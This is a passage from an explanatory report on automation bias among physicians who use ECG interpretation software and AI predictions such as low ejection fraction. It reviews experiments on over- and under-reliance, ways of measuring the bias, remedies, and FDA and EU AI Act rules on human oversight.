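Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, so a general habit of care could explain both the feeling and the checking. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not appeared.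 A physician who sincerely reports checking the tracing could be mistaken in the same way.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can compare the accuracy of readings made with and without the software, or count how often its wrong advice leads someone to abandon a correct judgment. The two methods can give very different results for the same readings.

Suppose a physician reads 100 ECGs without a printed statement and gets 60 right. A month later she rereads them, each with a wrong statement, and gets 45 right, having changed 20 correct readings to wrong ones and 5 wrong readings to correct ones. Her accuracy has fallen by 15 percentage points, or 25% of its earlier value. She made a harmful change in 20% of all readings, or 33% of those she first got right. All four figures are correct, so a reported "automation bias rate" is hard to interpret without its denominator.

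People also change their minds without advice. If the physician would have reversed 8 of her 60 correct readings on a second attempt anyway, the statements account for only 12 of the 20 reversals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate, within the 6% to 11% range from earlier medical studies. The experts did not repeat the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency.

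For advice in the form of a number, researchers can calculate how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's cancer risk estimates. Neither figure is evidence of bias in itself, because moving halfway is about right if the physician and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. A physician is biased towards the AI if she gives its advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and researchers can establish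 that only if they know how accurate both are.

### Three ECG experiments

In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti ran an early experiment in which thirty residents, physicians still in specialist training, read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis. (This Tsai did not lead the Taiwanese trial of alerts.) The computer's wrong diagnoses significantly influenced the residents' readings, according to the summary by Novotny, Bond and colleagues in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*.

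Southern and Arnsten, in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), studied the treatment decisions doctors make after reading an ECG. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short case, read one ECG and chose a treatment. They drew their handouts from a concealed stack. On some handouts, the ECG carried a wrong computer statement of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. On the others, it carried no computer statement. According to a medical blog post, Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), the patient had normal coronary arteries and pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

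| | Wrong statement printed | No statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended reopening the coronary arteries, all residents | 30% | 10% |
| Recommended it, among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia | 54% | 25% |

The statement did not significantly affect how residents read the ECG (p = 0.62), but three times as many recommended an invasive procedure that the patient did not need. Southern and Arnsten conclude that a study that measures only readings will underestimate the harm from wrong statements.

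The residents who already saw ischaemia may have treated the computer as a second opinion that agreed with them. That would be sensible if the program's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Suppose a resident puts the chance of ischaemia at 60%, and a program is four times as likely to print "ischaemia" for patients who have it as for patients who don't. If their mistakes are unrelated, the program's agreement raises the chance to 86%. But both use the same tracing. Pericarditis raises the ST segment, as a heart attack does, so it can mislead both. If the program prints "ischaemia" on nearly every tracing that looks ischaemic to her, its agreement adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 60%. Southern and Arnsten used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another case.

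Novotny and colleagues collected many more readings by having 30 fellows at a hospital in Brno read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. Fifteen were cardiology fellows and fifteen were from other branches of internal medicine, and they were on average in their third year of postgraduate training. In one round, the ECGs had no diagnosis. In another, each ECG had one printed diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last, each ECG had four diagnoses, one of them correct. The fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10.

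Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analyse 9,000 readings from the same study design. The two papers almost certainly use the same readings, since 30 fellows each reading 100 ECGs three times makes 9,000, so they should count as one experiment.

| Round with one printed diagnosis | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct diagnosis | 89.6% | 87.5% |
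| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Average confidence when right, diagnosis correct | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| Average confidence when right, diagnosis wrong | 7.76 | 7.05 |

The fellows rejected most of the wrong diagnoses, so they were not simply copying. But with 15 fellows in each group and 50 wrongly labelled ECGs, each group made 750 readings, and at these rates the cardiology fellows accepted about 230 wrong diagnoses and the others about 317. Some fellows might have made the same mistakes without being shown a diagnosis, so the comparison with unaided readings matters. Bond and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 43.2% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the diagnosis was wrong. Their abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the earlier accuracy, but the drops are large either way.

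Wrong diagnoses from the software also lowered the fellows' confidence when they had read the ECG correctly. The difference was small, about half a point on the ten-point scale, but Bond and colleagues found that the fellows' confidence became a poorer predictor of their accuracy. A physician who asks a colleague for help only when she feels unsure would therefore ask about the wrong ECGs more often when the software has misled her.

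Half of the printed diagnoses in the experiment were wrong, a higher share than in ordinary practice. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found errors in about 39% of automatic readings of ECGs from 526 patients, though the share depends on what counts as an error. The high error rate in the experiment may have made the fellows suspicious, and they might be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from a program that is nearly always right.

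A mammography experiment fits this suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Mammograms differ from ECGs in too many ways to attribute the larger effect to the ten correct suggestions alone.

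### Wrong statements in ordinary practice

In the experiments, no patient's treatment depended on the reading, but *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined incorrect software diagnoses in primary care in one Swedish region. The software diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants.

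The physicians therefore let 40% of the wrong statements stand, close to the 42% that the non-cardiology fellows accepted in Brno. The Swedish study had no group of physicians who read the same ECGs without the program's statements, so it cannot show how many errors they would have made unaided. It also included only ECGs that the program had labeled as atrial fibrillation, so it has no data on cases that both the program and the physician missed.

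*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) covers 159,630 ECGs from routine practice. Physicians changed about 30% of the automated interpretations, more often outside working hours and when the heart rate was abnormal or the QRS complex was long. The paper describes an increasing trend with experience, but physicians with 16 to 23 years of experience had the highest rate it gives, 41.5%, compared with 24.7% for those with less than 15 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36. These rates show how much physicians relied on the software, but not whether they relied on it too much, because a change is not necessarily a correction and an accepted interpretation may have been right.

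### The evidence was on the page

In the Brno experiment, three experienced cardiologists decided the true diagnoses by reading the tracings, so a fellow who accepted a wrong diagnosis had the evidence against it on the same sheet of paper. The Swedish physicians could have looked for P waves. The pathologists could see the cells they were counting, and the radiologists could see the mammogram.

Southern and Arnsten's case is less clear, because the final proof came from examining the coronary arteries. But an experienced reader could at least have doubted the printed statement, since pericarditis usually raises the ST segment in most leads, while a blocked artery typically affects the leads that face one region of the heart.

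The researchers could call the errors bias because they knew what a careful reader would have concluded from the same material and measured how far the printed advice moved readers from that conclusion.

### Why harder checks lead to more errors

Psychologists first linked automation bias to doing several things at once, as the students with the joystick did, but it also occurs when people have only one task. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2017 work by David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and others suggesting that difficulty verifying the output may contribute to the bias.

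A simple calculation shows why it would. Let *q* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the time a physician would spend to avoid the error, and *c* the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile if *q* × *d* × *L* is larger than *c*. The table assumes that 10% of statements are wrong and that avoiding an error is worth 30 minutes.

| | Easy check, such as looking for P waves | Hard check, such as comparing several old tracings |
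|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Chance of finding an error | 90% | 30% |
| Expected gain | 2.7 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Worth doing | Yes | No |
| Wrong statements accepted | 10% | 100% if she skips the check, 70% if not |

When the software's statement is hard to check, physicians have less reason to check it and are more likely to make a mistake when they do, so more wrong statements get through. Physicians in a hurry have even less reason to check. In the pathology experiment, time pressure increased reliance on the AI and made errors larger but not more frequent.

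Differences between readers point the same way, because checking is harder for less skilled readers. The non-cardiology fellows accepted more wrong diagnoses than the cardiology fellows, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the least experienced radiologists lost the most accuracy. But experienced readers are also more confident in their own judgment, and Rosbach and colleagues found that both experience and confidence in the unaided estimates were associated with less reliance on the AI. A better test would give the same readers wrong statements, some easier to check than others, for instance about the rhythm and about bundle branch block. Novotny and colleagues had too few ECGs of each kind for that comparison.

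### Remedies

If a printed diagnosis discourages physicians from examining the tracing, software could withhold it until they have recorded their own reading. The physician would then read the tracing without knowing the program's diagnosis, and could look again if the two disagreed. She would still benefit from correct diagnoses, because she would see them before making her decision. Hospitals would have to stop printing the diagnosis at the top of the page, and a physician in a hurry could still record a careless reading just to reveal it.

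The pathology experiment tested this remedy only partly. Every expert first made an estimate alone, and the AI's figure still carried almost as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's own. But the first estimates were two weeks old by then, and the experts may have forgotten them. An expert who had written one down a minute earlier might defend it more firmly. Southern and Arnsten's result suggests another limit. The residents read the ECG much the same with and without the statement, so a reading made beforehand would probably not have prevented the extra recommendations for an invasive procedure. To prevent those, the physician would have to write down her treatment plan too.

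Novotny and colleagues recommend printing several possible diagnoses, which they suggest prevents readers from fixing on one answer. In their test, the odds of a correct reading were 4.43 times as high with four printed diagnoses as with none, and 10.87 times as high with a single correct diagnosis. However, the test favoured the list because the list always contained the correct diagnosis, which real software cannot guarantee. A fellow who guessed from it would have been right a quarter of the time. The list also always came last, when the fellows had already seen the same ECGs twice.

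*SPICED ACS* proposes printing the program's certainty next to its diagnosis so that physicians know which diagnoses to check more closely. This can help only if the certainty is calibrated. If diagnoses marked "95% certain" are wrong a third of the time, the number will discourage physicians from checking the ones that most need it.

Explaining a model's predictions did little to improve clinicians' accuracy in at least one experiment outside cardiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model and 63.9% of the time when those predictions came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

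Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, is therefore a little too pessimistic about commission errors when it concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias. Training can teach a physician to question a statement the software makes, but it is harder to teach her to question the absence of one.

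*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses designs that add friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that make users reflect before they accept an output. Having physicians read the tracing before they see the program's printout is one such obstacle. It may also help with omission errors if the physician follows a fixed order. A physician who always checks the rate, the rhythm, the intervals and the ST segments first will measure the QT interval whether or not the program mentions it.

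## Whether the automation-bias findings apply to predictions nobody can check

In the experiments with older ECG software, readers could see evidence against a wrong diagnosis on the tracing, but a physician who receives a wrong prediction of a low ejection fraction sees nothing there that contradicts it. She may still accept the prediction too easily, but researchers cannot prove this by pointing to evidence she overlooked.

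### The argument against applying them

One could argue that the automation-bias findings do not apply to these predictions at all. Automation bias means neglecting available evidence that contradicts a machine. The tracing contains no evidence that a physician can recognise about hidden atrial fibrillation or biological age, and little about the ejection fraction. A physician who accepts a wrong prediction about one of these is therefore not neglecting evidence, so her mistake is not automation bias. She is like someone who acts on a blood result without knowing that the laboratory mixed up two samples.

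If physicians cannot check a prediction on the tracing, telling them to look harder at it would not help, and only better networks and more reference tests could reduce the errors.

The argument works only if the tracing is the only evidence that counts. Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias covers seeking information as well as processing it, so a physician can show the bias by not looking up something she could easily have found. Without a limit, every physician who orders no echocardiogram after a negative output would count as biased. Opening last year's echocardiogram report takes a minute, while a new scan can take an hour and often needs a referral. A sensible limit is the evidence a careful physician would have looked for, given the effort of getting it and the patient's risk.

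The argument also leaves out the network's track record. A physician who starts heart failure drugs on an alert with an 11% chance of being right trusts it too much, and that is also automation bias, even if nothing she knows about the patient contradicts the alert.

### Contrary evidence outside the tracing

Physicians rarely have only the tracing, and other information can count against an output.

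| Evidence | Output it counts against | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness and swollen legs | Negative for low ejection fraction | Moderate, because other illnesses cause both |
| Normal echocardiogram last week | Positive for low ejection fraction | Strong, unless the patient has since had a heart attack or similar event |
| Low NT-proBNP in the blood | Positive for low ejection fraction | Moderate |
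| Atrial fibrillation on an old recording | Negative for hidden atrial fibrillation | Decisive |
| Swapped electrodes or a paced rhythm | Any output | Removes the reason to believe the output without supporting the opposite |
| None | ECG age read as biological age | None |

The argument therefore holds for ECG age and nearly holds for a positive hidden-atrial-fibrillation alert in a patient without symptoms, where only long monitoring could provide evidence against the alert. It is weakest for low ejection fraction, because physicians usually know something about the patient that is relevant to how well the heart pumps.

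### A breathless patient with a negative output

A 66-year-old man has been breathless on the stairs for a month, and his ankles swell by the evening. His physician puts the chance of a low ejection fraction at 40% and is about to order an echocardiogram. She records an ECG first, and the AI prediction is negative for low ejection fraction. She decides that the problem must be his lungs and prescribes an inhaler instead of ordering the echocardiogram, so she misses that his ejection fraction is 30%.

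At the accuracy the Mayo network reached in 2019, 13.7% of patients with weak hearts and 85.7% of patients without them get a negative output. Among 1,000 patients like this man, that is 55 of the 400 with weak hearts and 514 of the 600 without. The chance of a weak heart after a negative output is therefore 55 in 569, or about 10%. The table compares this with the result for a patient whose chance was 2% beforehand, and with the result using the much lower, very uncertain sensitivity from the Russian survey.

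| Network's accuracy | Chance after a negative output, if 2% before | Chance after a negative output, if 40% before |
|---|---|---|
| As at the Mayo Clinic in 2019 | 0.3% | 10% |
| As in the Russian general population | 1.5% | 33% |

By the rule from the knee patient's case, a scan is worthwhile at a 10% chance of a weak heart if the benefit of finding one is at least nine times the burden of a needless scan. That is almost certainly true for a breathless man with a treatable condition, so the negative output was no reason to cancel the scan.

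This is automation bias, even though nothing on the tracing contradicted the output, because the contrary evidence was in the history the physician had just taken. She was right to lower her estimate, but she treated 10% as zero.

If the man had come for a routine check without symptoms, his chance of having the condition after the negative output would have been 0.3%, and most physicians would reasonably have ordered no further tests. If he did have it, his physician would have missed it because of bad luck, not automation bias.

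A physician who suspected asthma from the start might never have considered an echocardiogram. The record would show a negative output, an inhaler and no scan, just as it would if the physician had skipped the scan because of the output, but the network would not have caused the mistake. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by comparing physicians who see the outputs with physicians who don't. EAGLE made that comparison and found no sign that negative outputs led clinicians to cancel scans.

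### Following a wrong output

Clinicians had contrary evidence of this scattered kind in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a trial that the section on older software mentioned for its explanations. In the trial, 457 American hospital clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI,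 despite explanations*.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). No single finding in these cases settles the diagnosis, whereas regular P waves rule out atrial fibrillation. The task is therefore more like judging a low-ejection-fraction alert than reading a rhythm, so physicians would probably follow some wrong alerts even when the patient's history gave reason to doubt them.

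The size of the effect may differ for predictions that physicians cannot check. The clinicians in the trial had their own diagnoses to abandon, whereas a physician who has only an ECG has hardly any opinion about the ejection fraction. She might follow wrong outputs more often because she has no estimate of her own to compare them with, or less often because she knows that she cannot check them.

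The harm from a false alert also depends on what physicians do next. They usually respond to a low-ejection-fraction alert by ordering an echocardiogram, which shows whether the alert was wrong. The residents who recommended an invasive procedure after a false ischaemia statement chose a treatment rather than a test. The risk of treating a patient because of a false alert is higher for hidden atrial fibrillation, because a physician might prescribe anticoagulants and no test can quickly refute the alert.

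### Missing disease after a negative or missing output

Some developers suggest that a model should withhold outputs it is likely to get wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, using similar cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half saw all the model's outputs. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any output the researchers had marked for withholding. The table covers only the conditions whose outputs they had marked.

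| | No AI | Outputs shown | Outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the outputs removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians apparently took a withheld output as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions the model did report may also have come to mind more easily. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which outputs to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld outputs were wrong. A real system would have to choose based on its own uncertainty and would presumably choose less well.

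ECG networks can often return no result, and Anumana's device rejected about one recording in eight. A physician who takes a missing result to mean that the patient is probably fine would make the same mistake as the clinicians in the experiment.

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, by Mahdavi, White and colleagues, compared cardiologists' readings of stress echocardiograms for signs of coronary artery disease with the output of an AI system in 854 patients. Stress echocardiograms are ultrasound scans of the heart before and during exercise or a stimulating drug, and physicians can read them themselves.

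| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI: no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The AI gave no result for 222 scans because of their image quality, but cardiologists could read all except three of these. They also read 77 scans as positive that the AI had rated low risk. Mahdavi and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so either the AI or the cardiologists may have been wrong in those 77 cases. The cardiologists could disagree with the AI because they could see how the heart wall moved. A physician cannot check a prediction of low ejection fraction on the ECG tracing, so she can question a negative or missing output only by using the patient's history, examination or other tests. Missed diagnoses after a negative output are therefore the automation-bias finding most likely to apply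 to these predictions, and they may well be more frequent.

### Harder checks

People accept more wrong statements when checking takes more effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on this with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

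Without the route, people accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Seeing the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route, because following a line is much quicker than searching the whole maze. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

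Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, examined 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had also produced such a gain. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which may have influenced their judgement.

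The maze findings do not automatically apply to predictions that physicians cannot check on the tracing. Anyone with enough patience could solve the mazes, so a harder maze only made checking take more effort. When a tracing has no recognisable sign, a physician cannot find the answer however long she looks, so she has no reason to try. Fok and Weld point out that someone who can't verify a maze answer has to either trust the AI blindly or disregard it. A physician might follow every alert or ignore them all, and the maze experiments do not show which.

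The finding applies to checking a prediction with an echocardiogram. Physicians will probably check less at a hospital with a four-month wait for the scan than at one that can scan a flagged patient the same afternoon, because the check is harder to get.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. They write that most of the nine involved forecasts, such as whether a criminal will reoffend, and suggest that the difficulty of such tasks may increase the bias. But they cite only four studies for this, and all four recruited paid online workers, who had little reason to examine the AI's advice carefully. Three studies in which experts did tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. The counts are also unreliable, because the list of nine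 includes one study twice.

Low ejection fraction is a present condition, so predicting it does not fit Ziadeh and Knoche's category of forecasts either. It is closer to what they call an inferential task, in which people draw conclusions about the present from incomplete data. Their survey is therefore weak evidence that physicians will over-rely on ECG predictions.

### Less experienced readers

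In the Brno and mammography experiments, wrong advice tended to mislead less experienced readers more than experienced ones. If this is because experienced readers check images better, the gap should shrink when readers can't check the output against the image. Cardiologists reading ECGs for structural heart disease did only slightly better than someone who answered "no disease" every time, so their skill with tracings would do little to protect them from wrong predictions.

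Experience with patients could still help. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong outputs lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain this difference. The difference could come from medical knowledge, confidence or a habit of deferring to others.

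Less experienced readers may also be right to rely more on the network. If a trainee detects weak hearts less reliably than a cardiologist, the same output should change the trainee's mind more often. A difference in reliance is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the difference in skill justifies.

### What happens to the remedies

A physician cannot read the ejection fraction from the tracing, so she has no reading of her own to record before she sees the output. But she can first write down how likely she thinks a weak heart is from the history and examination. The breathless man's physician would have written "40%", and seeing this revised to 10% on the printout would have made it harder for her to cancel the scan without thinking.

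In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter form of independence. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news, this was on average about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The method requires people who can do the task on their own. In a set of hotel reviews where people spotted fakes barely better than chance, showing them the AI's advice with explanations worked better in some comparisons.

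In the EchoNext reader study, cardiologists alone were 64% accurate and the model was 77% accurate. At those accuracies, this procedure would be right about 76% of the time if the cardiologists' mistakes were unrelated to one another's and to the model's. That would be better than the 69% that cardiologists reached when they saw the model's output, but no better than the model alone, and 42% of the tracings would need a second cardiologist.

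Printing several diagnoses helped the fellows in Brno because they could compare each with the tracing. If a printout lists both "low ejection fraction" and "normal ejection fraction", a physician can't compare either with the tracing. A printed probability is more useful here than next to a rhythm label, because she can use it to decide how much weight to give an output she can't check. But the probability must be calibrated, and EchoNext-Mini's probabilities for single conditions were not.

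Explanations could still expose an obvious fault, for instance if a heat map highlighted the spikes of a pacemaker, but physicians may not notice it. In the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps of the X-rays highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, yet clinicians did little better with them than without. Heat maps also added little for experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added.

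Training physicians to question printed statements would help if it taught them where a network tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Physicians could similarly learn to discount outputs for patients with pacemakers, or to expect more misses in people under 40. Urging them to try harder would help less. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent, because they could find the way out with more effort. Physicians cannot check these predictions by studying the tracing harder, so they can only order more scans.

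### Ignoring a model that is better than the reader

A physician can also give an output too little weight. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, people lost more by ignoring its correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

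Cardiologists in the EchoNext reader study also relied on the model too little, since they would have scored higher by copying it every time. They scored 69%, the same as if they had switched to the model's answer in a random 38% of disagreements.

The cardiologists surveyed by Mahdavi and colleagues would probably also favour their own judgement. The 61 British consultants said that, in a hypothetical disagreement with an AI over coronary disease, they would need on average 65% to 69% confidence in their own diagnosis to take no further action. If a cardiologist's confidence is accurate, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and the AI is equally good at recognising sick and healthy patients, she should prefer her own answer only when her confidence exceeds the AI's accuracy. A threshold of 69% would then be too low for an AI that is right 77% of the time. Most respondents said they would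 order more tests when they disagreed with the AI. That is sensible for low ejection fraction, but no test can settle a disagreement about ECG age.

Many studies judge reliance by whether the AI's output was correct, so agreeing with a wrong output counts as overreliance and rejecting a correct one counts as underreliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that a person can't know whether she relied appropriately until she learns the result. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate when a person should expect it to do better than she would.

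How over-reliance is measured matters a great deal for predictions that are usually wrong. If each alert has an 11% chance of being right, a physician who orders an echocardiogram after every one would be over-relying in 89% of cases when judged by outcomes, even though ordering the scans is the best policy. A physician who ignored every alert would be right 89% of the time but would miss every weak heart the network had found. "Bias" should therefore mean giving an output more or less weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant, whether or not it turns out to be correct. By that definition, a physician can also be biased against the machine, and accepting a wrong prediction is not enough to show bias towards it.

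The studies using mazes, vignettes of respiratory failure and the Brno ECGs all included wrong outputs, but none tested wrong ECG predictions that physicians could not check on the tracing. The EchoNext reader study comes closest, because about 23% of the model's answers were wrong. However, its accuracy figures combine the readings where the model was right with those where it was wrong.

Researchers could test physicians' trust in the network directly by asking them to estimate the chance of a low ejection fraction from a patient's history, showing them an output of known accuracy, and asking for a new estimate. With the 2019 figures, a physician who starts at 40% should move to about 80% after a positive output and about 10% after a negative one. Moving to 95% or 1% would show too much trust in the network, and moving only to 50% or 35% would show too little. Researchers could measure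 this for both correct and wrong outputs, without needing contrary evidence on the tracing.

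## Human oversight and responsibility when the overseer cannot check

American and European law both rely partly on health professionals to guard against wrong outputs. In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if a professional can review the basis of its recommendations. In the European Union, manufacturers of medical AI will have to design it so that people can oversee it. A physician who cannot check a prediction on the tracing can do only part of what these rules expect.

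### The American exemption

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
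- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the January updates as incremental. At a March town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said the statutory conditions had not changed. But the FDA now considers urgency only under the independent-review condition. It reasons that automation bias increases when a physician must act at once, because she has no time to weigh other information.

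ECG software fails the condition about signals because the FDA counts the ECG waveform as a pattern. Software that analyses the waveform to detect arrhythmias or structural abnormalities is therefore a device, and so is a program that reads only five successive intervals between heartbeats and suggests follow-up testing.

The independent-review condition therefore never determines whether ECG software is a regulated device. A program that prints "atrial fibrillation", which a reader can confirm in seconds, and one that predicts low ejection fraction are both devices because they analyse the waveform. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions. However, a program that made the same prediction from an ECG would be a device.

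If the independent-review condition did apply, a deep-learning ECG model would probably fail it. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. A manufacturer could do that for an ECG network, which would give physicians a track record. But the FDA also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because the professional has no information about the key variables behind its recommendation. A physician has the same difficulty with a deep network's score, though not with the five-measurement model from Stanford.

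Software that fails a condition can still reach the market, but the FDA can require evidence from the manufacturer, as it did for Anumana's device. The agency then judges the network's track record rather than its output for one patient.

An uncheckable prediction might also enter exempt software indirectly. The FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if people use them as the device's labelling directs. A separate program could take the result "positive for low ejection fraction" from a patient's record, combine it with his symptoms and list an echocardiogram among the next steps. The physician could review everything this program did but could not check its most important input. The guidance contains no such example, so the FDA might not accept this reading. An ECG age would be harder to use this way, because well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's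 relevance.

### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as amended up to July 2026. Manufacturers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people a hospital assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of mentioning this bias explicitly.

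Making physicians aware of over-reliance is a modest remedy, since training in the cockpit experiments reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Manufacturers can warn about it, but hospitals decide how many alerts physicians receive and how soon an echocardiogram is available.

When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data, the Act prohibits the user from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for medical predictions. One would achieve little here, because two physicians with the same tracing could not confirm an ejection fraction any better than one could.

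Allgårdh and colleagues note that ECG networks count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if they are medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. Lawmakers postponed the duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the necessary standards and guidance were not ready. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as biometrics and employment (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

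Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that draft Commission guidelines treat inferring a patient's health status from signals such as an ECG as high-risk biometric categorisation. If the final guidelines keep this, an app that sells ECG age as a wellness figure could be high-risk from the earlier date of December 2027, even if it is not a medical device.

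### Overseeing an ECG age

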